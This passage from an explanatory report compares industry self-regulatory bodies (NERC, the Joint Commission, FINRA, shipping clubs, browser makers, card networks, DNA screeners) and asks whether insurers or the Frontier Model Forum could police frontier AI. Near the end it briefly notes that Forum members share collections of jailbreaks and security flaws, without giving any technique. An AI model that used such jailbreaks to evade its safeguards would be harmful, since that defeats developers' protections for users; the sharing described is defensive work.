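As the threat weakens, each firm is willing to do less, so the body needs more members to share the work. Once the threat's probability falls below about one in nine, even all ten firms together won't act. A body could therefore gain members shortly before it collapses, if the firms can recruit them.

Policing the agreement also costs money, and *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) adds that cost to this kind of model. If the members in the ten-firm example had to spend 50 on inspections, four firms would keep 62.5 each and prefer the tax. They would need a fifth member, and each would then keep 74.

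These models fit some of the European evidence. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found a lot of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations. The agency thought the free-riding might not do much harm to environmental results but could make the agreements unstable.

But a threat doesn't guarantee that firms will agree on what to do. Walker describes a German law that let the packaging industry regulate itself under an explicit threat of legislation. A similar attempt in England failed because the industry could not agree on standards.

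### Will a body inspect its members more strictly?

A self-regulatory body might survive the threat of government intervention by making a show of checking its members. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models brokers who can cheat their customers. In the model, a body that serves its members investigates less often than customers would like. If the government might step in, the body investigates more, but only enough to keep the government out.

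For example, suppose brokers report 100 poor investment results, some of which may hide fraud. The government wants 30 investigations, while the brokers' body would prefer 5. Each investigation costs 1 if the body does it and 3 if the government does, and customers pay either way. If the government waits to see what the body does and then makes up the difference, there will be 30 investigations whatever the body chooses. If the body did only 5, customers would pay 80 and some would leave. If it did all 30, they would pay only 30. The body therefore does all 30 itself.

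This depends on the government being able to see how many investigations the body really carries out. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) considers a body that can announce more investigations than it carries out. The government expects this and does all 30 investigations itself. The body then has no reason to do any, and customers pay 90.

Laboratory experiments support both predictions. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016), by van Koten and Andreas Ortmann, tested the version in which the government sees the body's choice first, and van Koten's later experiments tested the one in which it doesn't. Van Koten suggests light supervision, in which the government checks that the body does what it has announced and penalises it if it doesn't. That would have been difficult with the chemical industry's code in the 1990s, when companies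 graded themselves.

Stricter checking by a body may also harm customers. In another model, from *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), a self-regulator's investigations can displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere. Members can gain from this while customers lose. A safety body could have the same effect if buyers stopped asking questions because they assumed somebody else was checking.

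### What happens when the threat fades?

One online advertising body shrank when official interest declined. Advertising networks set up the Network Advertising Initiative around 2000, when the US Federal Trade Commission was pressing for privacy protections. According to a 2011 history by the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, it began with about a dozen members, fell to as few as two within a few years, and grew again when the commission returned to the subject later in the decade. The dot-com crash also put some advertising companies out of business, so the weaker threat of regulation does not explain the whole decline. But the later recovery is what one would expect if companies were joining to keep regulators away.

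Firms can also join late and do little. In the 1990s, the Department of Energy ran the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme with American electric utilities to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) found that the utilities that joined early had faced more political pressure than those that joined later. The late joiners invested significantly less but could still advertise their participation.

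### Do government-sponsored programmes do better?

Government sponsorship alone does not give a programme power over its members. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 Program asked companies to cut certain toxic emissions by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, but companies could decline or miss the targets without penalty.

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes from 1999 to 2007. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), the programmes fell short of expectations. Darnall suggested that companies outside a programme may set themselves harder goals than the programme does. The nine studies measured changes in pollution, recycling or legal compliance, which makes them more useful than companies' own claims of success. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who studied the 33/50 Program, cite evidence that firms'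 voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased and may have been only greenwash. Their own study used the compulsory register of toxic emissions instead.

Coglianese and Nash think politics keeps voluntary government programmes weak. An agency that generously rewards companies it regulates risks accusations of favouritism, so it tends to offer little or demand a lot of paperwork in return. They predict that few companies will join any government programme that asks much of them.

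Government sponsorship affects which firms join a programme. In *Sponsorship matters*, Darnall, Potoski and Prakash (2010) examined nearly 300 organisations and 19 programmes, some sponsored by government and others by industry. Managers who thought outsiders influenced their environmental practices were more likely to take part in a programme. The kind they joined varied with whose pressure they felt, which suggests that companies choose a sponsor to impress a particular audience. Industry bodies and government programmes may therefore attract different firms, which would make their results hard to compare. The study covers why firms participate, so it doesn't show which kind of sponsor gets better results.

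### What changed when electricity rules became law?

American utilities founded the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout in the Northeast. It wrote voluntary rules for operating the shared grid, where one company's mistake can cut off power to other companies' customers. By the late 1990s, NERC wanted Congress to make its rules enforceable, because utilities facing new competition were less willing to bear costs for the common good. Competition had similarly weakened support for gas research.

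Congress had not acted by 14 August 2003, when a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarises the causes as operator error, line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which keeps voltage stable, in the area served by the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. The task force found violations of NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine anyone for them.

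The task force called the causes of the 2003 blackout "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). NERC had survived for 35 years on voluntary rules, but those rules had not got utilities to fix faults they already knew about. The task force's first demand was compulsory rules with substantial penalties. It also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the firms it oversaw.

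The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided both money and authority. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC in 2006 to set and enforce reliability standards for the power grid, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Voluntary | Compulsory for owners, operators and users of the main grid |
| Penalties | None with legal force | Up to $1 million a day for each violation, a limit that has since risen with inflation |
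| NERC's funding | Regional councils of utilities | Charges on electricity suppliers that FERC approves |
| Supervision | No government agency in charge of it | FERC approves its rules and budget and can review its penalties |

NERC and FERC have imposed some large penalties. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million in 2009 over a 2008 blackout, and a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations of cybersecurity rules. Many penalties are much smaller. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reports that Georgia Power, which has billions of dollars in revenue, agreed to pay only $175,000 for breaking NERC's standards.

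Utilities still break the rules often. Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, while the most violated operations and planning standard accounted for 89 (RTO Insider, *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*, 2026). These figures don't show that compliance has got worse, since utilities had much less reason to report violations when the rules were voluntary. NERC and its regional bodies cut their case backlog by nearly half in 2025, but this reflects how quickly they process violations rather than how safe the grid is.

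North America has had no blackout as large as the one in 2003 since the rules became binding, but this is weak evidence of success because blackouts of that size were already rare. Cold weather is a better test, because NERC at first relied on voluntary advice even after it had gained legal power. After freezing temperatures shut down power stations in Texas in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment, and NERC issued guidance but no binding rule. Ten years later, another freeze disabled many power stations and gas facilities. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and over 200 died.

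The official inquiry found that many power station owners had still not prepared properly. Binding cold-weather standards began to take effect in 2023. The comparison suggests that the legal power to make rules has little effect until the body uses it, but it doesn't show that a binding rule would have prevented the disaster, partly because NERC had no authority over the gas suppliers.

NERC now has roughly the kind of supervision van Koten recommends. In December 2024, FERC ordered NERC to report measures of how well it writes and enforces standards, and NERC responded with its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025). FERC can therefore check NERC's performance as well as that of utilities.

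### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

American medical and hospital associations helped set up what is now the Joint Commission in 1951 to inspect hospitals that volunteered. In 1965, the law that created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, treated hospitals accredited by the commission as meeting most of the programme's conditions for payment. Hospitals could instead qualify through an inspection by a state agency, but few could afford to forgo both.

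In a 2018 study in the medical journal BMJ, Lam and colleagues compared hospitals accredited by private bodies, mostly the Joint Commission, with hospitals inspected by state agencies. The study covered more than 4 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals.

| Result within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
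| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions was statistically significant by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors. Government inspectors visited the unaccredited hospitals, so the study can't show how much inspection itself helps. It suggests that private inspection is about as good as the government's, which matters if private inspectors are cheaper or know more.

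Some evidence suggests that the visits themselves change what hospitals do. In 2017 the physician Anupam Jena and two colleagues compared weeks when the Joint Commission arrived unannounced with the weeks before and after. Of patients admitted during a visit, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the other weeks. The gap was smaller after adjusting for differences between patients, but staff seem to have been more careful while inspectors were in the building, and some of that care seems to have disappeared when they left.

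The Joint Commission earns much of its income from the hospitals it inspects, which gives it a reason not to fail them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals had kept their accreditation in 2014 while breaking Medicare's safety rules. Until a 2008 law changed this, the Medicare statute gave the commission's hospital programme a special status, so it didn't have to apply for government approval as its competitors did. This legal backing protected the commission's position without giving the government much control over its work.

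### Why can't a stockbroker leave FINRA?

The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed stockbrokers to form associations to police themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Only one general association registered, the National Association of Securities Dealers, in 1939. Joining was voluntary at first, but the law let the association stop its members from giving outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which would normally be risky under competition law. Firms that stayed out lost business.

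In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that trade with the public. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 firms. It charges them according to their income, staff and trading, and collects fees for services such as registering brokers. A firm that refuses to pay can lose its membership and therefore its right to do business.

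Legal backing didn't stop the association from favouring its members. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police the dealers properly and that they had too much influence over it. The association had to separate its regulatory work from its running of the market and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. It acted only when outsiders forced it to, even though it had the power to punish its members and they could not have left.

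FINRA's records show that misconduct remains common among financial advisers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7 percent of American advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. Nobody knows how many advisers would have cheated without FINRA, so these figures don't show whether it works. But the extent of misconduct would have been much harder to measure without the records FINRA requires firms to file.

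Some critics think that FINRA is no longer a self-regulatory body. Peirce argues in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that its governance no longer makes it accountable to the industry, and that it has broad powers without the public accountability of a government regulator. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* warns that a private body's decision can escape close scrutiny twice, because judges often defer to agencies and agencies may defer to the private bodies they supervise.

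Firms have also challenged FINRA's powers under the US Constitution. After FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, the company argued that a private organisation could not exercise that much government power. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court refused to halt the rest of the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Courts have disagreed about whether Congress gave too much power to a private safety authority for horse racing, and that same month the Supreme Court sent several cases on the question back to the lower courts.

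The Alpine decision leaves FINRA's compulsory membership and fees in place, but delays its most severe punishment until a government agency has had a chance to review it. Anyone who copies FINRA for another industry, as some have proposed for AI, would need an agency with the staff and expertise to do those reviews.

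## Can insurers, customers or platforms take the government's place?

A safety body doesn't need to punish its members if a company they all depend on will refuse to serve firms that break the rules. In the five-firm example, a firm loses 6 by paying its share. If an insurer sells cover only to firms that pay their share, and each firm gains more than 6 from buying the cover, every firm will pay. Competition law is also less of an obstacle, because it mainly restricts agreements among rivals, and a single company can usually choose its own customers.

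The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer gives its members a commercial reason to stay in INPO. Shipping insurers, browser makers, card networks and clothing brands have also enforced rules by threatening to withhold their business, with varying help from governments.

### What happens to a ship without insurance?

A shipowner whose tanker runs aground may owe far more than the ship is worth. Most owners insure against such claims through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The International Group of P&I Clubs says its twelve clubs cover about 87 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs compete for members but share large claims. In 2023 each club paid the first $10 million of a claim itself and split the next portion with the others.

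Shipowners own the clubs, so a careless member costs the others money. Suppose ten owners each pay 10 a year and the club expects claims of 100. If one owner neglects its ships and its expected claims rise from 10 to 40, all ten must pay 13 unless the club charges that owner more or refuses to insure it. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) gives this as the reason for making members contribute fairly. It also limits how far one club can undercut another's prices to win its members, which makes it harder for an owner with a bad record to escape a high premium by switching clubs.

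Classification societies do much of the routine checking. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, dates from 1760, when London insurers wanted to know the condition of the ships they were covering. Today these societies write technical rules for hulls and engines and survey ships for compliance. The clubs generally require a ship to stay "in class", meaning certified by a society.

Shipowners choose and pay classification societies, so an owner facing expensive repairs may look for a more lenient one. The leading societies tried to prevent this by agreeing that a society taking over a ship must make the owner complete any overdue repairs. The agreement didn't fully solve the problem. In December 1999 the *Erika*, an ageing tanker with a valid class certificate, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later held the society that had certified it partly responsible.

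Governments support the system in two ways. International conventions require tankers and most other large ships to carry oil pollution insurance. Port inspectors can also detain ships with serious defects, and European inspectors publish ship detention records grouped by classification society.

Tankers carrying Russian oil have shown how much this support matters. In 2011 the clubs covered over 95 percent of ocean-going tankers (Bardot 2011, *Overview of the Group and Club system*). From late 2022, Western sanctions barred the clubs from covering Russian oil sold above a set price. Hundreds of old tankers switched to other insurers, some of which may be unable to pay for a major spill. These tankers have kept trading because some ports accept that insurance. A club can therefore keep a ship out of business only where governments are strict about which insurers they accept.

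### Who pays to test a light switch?

Early electrical wiring started many fires, and fire insurers paid for the damage. In 1893 Chicago insurers hired an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair, and the next year they paid for him to open a small laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists the funding of electrical standards among several cases in which insurers made a new technology safer.

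Over roughly the next two decades, testing fees from manufacturers replaced the insurers' money. Manufacturers paid because insurers, shops and local inspectors looked for the laboratory's mark. This is a good example of a safety organisation outgrowing its sponsor, but the law now creates part of the demand for testing, even though no government pays for it. Many American building codes require a recognised laboratory's approval for electrical equipment, and federal workplace rules require it for some products.

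The change in funding also gave the laboratory customers with different interests. A fire insurer loses money if the laboratory approves a dangerous switch, while the switch's maker mainly wants it to pass. Since 1988, the federal government has recognised competing laboratories for workplace equipment, so manufacturers can shop around much as shipowners do. This is probably less harmful than in shipping, because the laboratories usually test against the same published standards.

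### How do browser makers discipline certificate issuers?

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser has a list of trusted issuers. Any issuer on the list can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless issuer endangers every site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and made false certificates that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within a month.

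Certificate issuers and browser makers write shared rules through the CA/Browser Forum. The decision about which issuers to trust belongs mainly to the browser makers, according to DigiCert, a large issuer. The forum doesn't make that decision, so issuers never have to vote to expel a competitor.

Violations are also unusually easy to find. Issuers send browser makers regular audit reports, and Google's Chrome browser requires issuers to record new certificates in logs that anyone can search. Google also uses its own monitoring software, according to *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024).

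Even very large certificate issuers have lost browsers' trust. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of the valid certificates on the web in 2015. AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority* (2024) recounts that Google found some of them had been issued improperly. In 2017, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec said Google was exaggerating the problem, but it sold its certificate business to DigiCert that year.

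Google next stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates. According to DigiCert, all three companies' cut-off dates fell in November 2024. Existing certificates kept working, so websites had time to find another issuer. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called Google's decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led to it. Early in 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor.

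No law required this, and no government paid for it. It is the clearest case of private companies enforcing an industry's safety rules on their own.

The same power lets browser makers overrule the forum. In 2019 most issuers voted against cutting the maximum life of a certificate from about two years to about one, and the proposal failed. Apple imposed the shorter limit anyway, and issuers complied. In 2025 Apple proposed reducing the limit to 47 days by 2029, and no issuer voted against the plan. The arguments may have convinced them, but they also knew that their votes in 2019 hadn't stopped Apple.

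Google also issues certificates, so it could gain customers when a competitor loses Chrome's trust. There is no good evidence that this influenced its decisions, and Apple and Mozilla reached the same conclusion about Entrust. Still, an issuer that Google treated unfairly would have nowhere else to appeal.

### Why do so many shops break the card companies' rules?

Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to write rules for protecting card data. The council can't fine anyone, but each card network can fine the banks that process shops' payments, under its contracts with them. If a shop breaks the rules, the network fines the shop's bank, and the bank passes the fine on to the shop. Shops put up with this because few can afford to stop taking cards.

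Compliance has been poor, even though this threat seems powerful. Verizon, which assesses companies against the rules, found that 55 percent of the organisations it checked in 2016 were fully compliant, but only 28 percent in 2019. Smaller shops usually grade themselves on a questionnaire, as chemical companies once did. Outside assessments aren't reliable either. The retailer Target passed one in September 2013, weeks before hackers began stealing 40 million card numbers from its systems.

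A card network earns money from each card payment, so it would lose revenue by banning a big retailer. Waiting for a theft and then demanding compensation costs the network much less, so shops with weak security pay only if they happen to suffer a theft.

The networks did better with a rule about who pays for fraud. In October 2015 they began making whichever side hadn't switched to chip technology, the shop or the card's issuer, pay for counterfeit card fraud in American shops. By Visa's own figures, this type of fraud had fallen by 87 percent by March 2019 at shops that had made the switch, though some criminals moved online, where chips don't help. The rule also had an advantage over the security code, because nobody had to inspect a shop's computers to apply it.

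### How clothing brands made factories safer

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. The accord eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories.

Each brand paid for independent inspections according to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The brands also agreed to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. Factory owners had previously been able to replace a demanding customer with a less demanding one, but now an owner who refused repairs would lose most of the big European buyers at once.

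The brands also had a free-riding problem, because each could save money by quietly continuing to buy from a dangerous factory. To deal with it, they agreed to let the unions take them to binding arbitration, with awards that national courts could enforce. Companies rarely volunteer for penalties that outsiders can impose on them. The unions brought two cases in 2016, and both brands settled. One paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

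Inspectors found more than 80,000 hazards in the first round of visits, and by 2021 factories had fixed over 90 percent of them. These figures measure repairs, not injuries, but missing fire doors and overloaded columns can clearly lead to deaths. Laura Boudreau (2024) provides experimental evidence that pressure from customers works, using 84 factories that supplied a separate group of mainly North American brands. When the brands enforced a Bangladeshi law on workplace safety committees at randomly chosen factories, compliance rose and some measures of safety improved, with no sign of harm to the business.

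Bangladeshi factory owners and officials resented the foreign inspectors, and a court case nearly closed the Accord's local office in 2018. In 2020, a national council of factory owners, brands and unions took over the inspections. The brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021 and extended it to Pakistan in 2023. The arrangement has outlasted the original scandal, though the factories now help run the body that inspects them. The arrangement has never covered the many workshops that don't sell to participating brands.

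### Why DNA suppliers want customers to be choosier

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, agree to screen both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that does this screening, says it costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. He adds that a supplier that doesn't screen may win the business.

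Most customers have no reason to punish a supplier that skips screening, because a researcher with a harmless order gets it sooner. A government that funds research can give them a reason. Suppose a supplier earns 20 per order before screening, and screening costs 3 per order. If some customers will buy only from suppliers that screen every order, screening becomes profitable once those customers place more than 15 percent of the supplier's orders. But if the supplier can screen only those customers' orders, it will probably do that instead.

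*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a funding requirement under President Biden. The April 2024 framework required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy from suppliers that screened (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

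The replacement came on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*, says that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT called it progress but warned that it requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. He hopes suppliers will respond by screening all customers, including those without federal money. The agency that has to run the scheme is not guaranteed enough funding.

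*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes support among some suppliers for turning voluntary screening into law. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require every supplier to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to act because the new policy doesn't reach private buyers. The consortium has survived for 17 years, but suppliers such as Gammack still aren't convinced that it can protect them from competitors who stay out.

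### Could an insurer police frontier AI?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout proposes that an insurer could become the central body through which frontier developers regulate themselves. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

Insurance can make firms less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm where firms already had too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with assets of 100 has a 1 percent chance each year of causing damage of 1,000. A precaution that costs 2 would halve that chance. Society would save an average of 5 a year, but the developer would save only 0.5, because it can't lose more than it owns.

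If the law made the developer buy cover of 500, a fair premium would be 5 without the precaution and 2.5 with it, so the precaution would pay for itself. An insurer that covered every developer would also have a reason to fund safety research, since it would benefit wherever the research prevented an accident, whereas a single developer would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals.

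Trout thinks this will happen only if the law requires the right kind of insurance. He compares two versions.

| | The version Trout expects to achieve little | The version he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | Mostly small, frequent accidents, with catastrophes easy to exclude | Specific catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
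| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with strong finances, and no subsidiaries that insure just their parent |

The ban on subsidiaries matters because a company that insures itself gets no independent check. But ordinary insurers may not want the business. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and expects a shortage of insurers willing to cover much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

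He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool run by the insurance industry if they don't. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does. American insurers are exempt from much of federal competition law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to cover a developer.

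This plan would replace government inspectors more than government authority, because a developer could decline to join the mutual if insurance weren't compulsory. An industry will sometimes form a mutual voluntarily. The utilities did, but they did so after an accident.

### What if nobody can price the risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, think insurers would do little to make AI safer, because cyber insurers had the same opportunity to improve security and mostly didn't. In 2012, American officials hoped that insurers would work out which security measures prevented attacks and offer discounts for them. Instead, most insurers used questionnaires and based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. If an AI insurer did the same, the premium in the example would stay at 5 whether or not the developer took the precaution, so the developer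 wouldn't take it.

Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages reckless expansion. A risky product that would earn 3 is worth launching if the developer expects to lose only 1 from accidents, but not if it has to pay a premium of 5. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks basic protections, and cyber insurers now often do. These points are reasonable, but such an insurer would do more to slow developers down and enforce minimum standards than to reward a company for being especially careful.

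Catastrophes are harder to insure because they can bring many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, each with a 1 percent chance of making a claim this year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25. If they all use the same model and its failure would affect them all, the average is still ten, but one year in a hundred brings 1,000 claims. In *The coverage gap*, aicentral reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but worried about a single failure that set off thousands of claims.

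The insurance market in 2026 partly supports the sceptics. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, and that the biggest developers can't buy the billions in cover they want. Insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American liability policies by the middle of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

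Trout wants to make this cover compulsory because he accepts that it won't appear without government intervention. He points out that insurers have priced some rare disasters well when they were looking for them, including nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI probably involves both kinds of risk.

Even compulsory insurance would give insurers no financial reason to require precautions that only make the worst disasters less severe. An insurer with a $2 billion limit pays the same for a $10 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that bankruptcy similarly limits developers' losses. It suggests that courts could impose punitive damages, an extra penalty, in smaller cases as a warning.

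### Why enforcers look after themselves first

Insurers, customers and platforms have power over a firm if it can't easily replace them. But they also have to be willing to use that power, and some lose far more than others by refusing to deal with a firm.

| Enforcer | Where a rejected firm can go | What the enforcer gives up | What it has little reason to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | Almost nowhere | Very little | Extra work for websites |
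| Shipowners' clubs | Other insurers, if ports accept them | One owner's premiums | Damage that owners don't have to pay for |
| Card networks | Cash or other payment systems | Fees on every sale | Thefts of data that don't lead to card fraud |
| Clothing brands | Other buyers | A cheap supplier | Hazards in factories they don't use |
| An AI mutual, as Trout proposes | Nowhere, if the law bans self-insurance | A large share of its income | Damage above the policy limit |

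Browser makers can make a threat that is almost impossible to escape, and they lose very little by carrying it out. An AI mutual would be in a weaker position. If it had five members paying equal premiums, cancelling one policy would cost it a fifth of its premiums, and the other four members would have to decide whether to do this to a competitor. Any body run by rivals has this difficulty, although an independent board might help.

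An insurer covering the whole industry could also have interests that conflict with safety. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of the industry. Trout warns that the insurer might therefore avoid discovering a better precaution, because every member that hadn't adopted it would become easier to sue. He prefers a law that makes developers pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were negligent, so that the insurer could save money only by preventing that harm.

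Governments often decide which harms private enforcers care about. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so banks and shops bear most of the cost of fraud and want the networks to reduce it. According to Gard's *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, shipowners founded their first protection club in 1855, after an 1846 British law made them liable for more deaths. Before that law, an owner had much less to lose from a fatal accident, and other owners had little reason to check how well he ran his ships.

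## What have the AI industry's existing safety bodies done, and who paid?

None of the AI industry's existing safety bodies can inspect or punish a frontier developer. They write guidance, fund research, test products and pass on warnings. Companies have paid for much of this work, with help from foundations and, in one case, a government agency. The companies' contributions have been tiny for firms of their size.

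### Who pays for the Frontier Model Forum?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop safety practices for the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the same six members. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain every absence, because the Forum's broad definition of a frontier model includes any general-purpose model that outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least a year.

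Members' fees fund the Forum, which had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum has not published what each company pays, but $2 million split among four founders and $3 million split among six members both work out to $500,000 per company. If each member does pay that amount, all the growth came from the two new members. By comparison, INPO charged utilities nearly $1 million per reactor in 2010.

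The Forum's first tax return, republished on the website Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024. The Forum spent just over $1 million that year, including about $202,000 on lawyers, $165,000 on advertising, and only about $81,000 on salaries for staff other than its director. The director started in October 2023 and the first employee under him in March 2024, which helps explain the low spending on salaries. The annual report doesn't give a current headcount.

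Each Forum member appoints one director. Anthropic (2023) and the other founders promised at launch that an advisory board would help guide its strategy, but the annual report lists only six directors, all from member companies, and doesn't mention an advisory board.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. These conditions have some substance, but they apply when a company joins, and the Forum's published rules don't mention inspecting, fining or expelling members afterwards.

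New members also promise to fund the Forum for at least three years, so their early payments are weak evidence that they would keep paying voluntarily. If the founders made the same promise at the launch, it expired in July 2026, while Amazon's and Meta's would run until May 2027. The Forum has not yet published accounts for the period since July 2026, but all four founders publicly supported its work later that year, which suggests they were still taking part.

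### What do members tell one another?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page rules out lobbying, so the Forum can't attract members the way the chemical association did. Its main members-only benefit is information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement to share warnings, which all six members signed in March 2025, 20 months after the launch. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

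Before the agreement, the Forum alerted researchers at member firms to lessons from work that other members were publishing anyway, including Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. But the Forum has published neither the agreement nor the number of reports, so outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or most of them just read what one or two send in.

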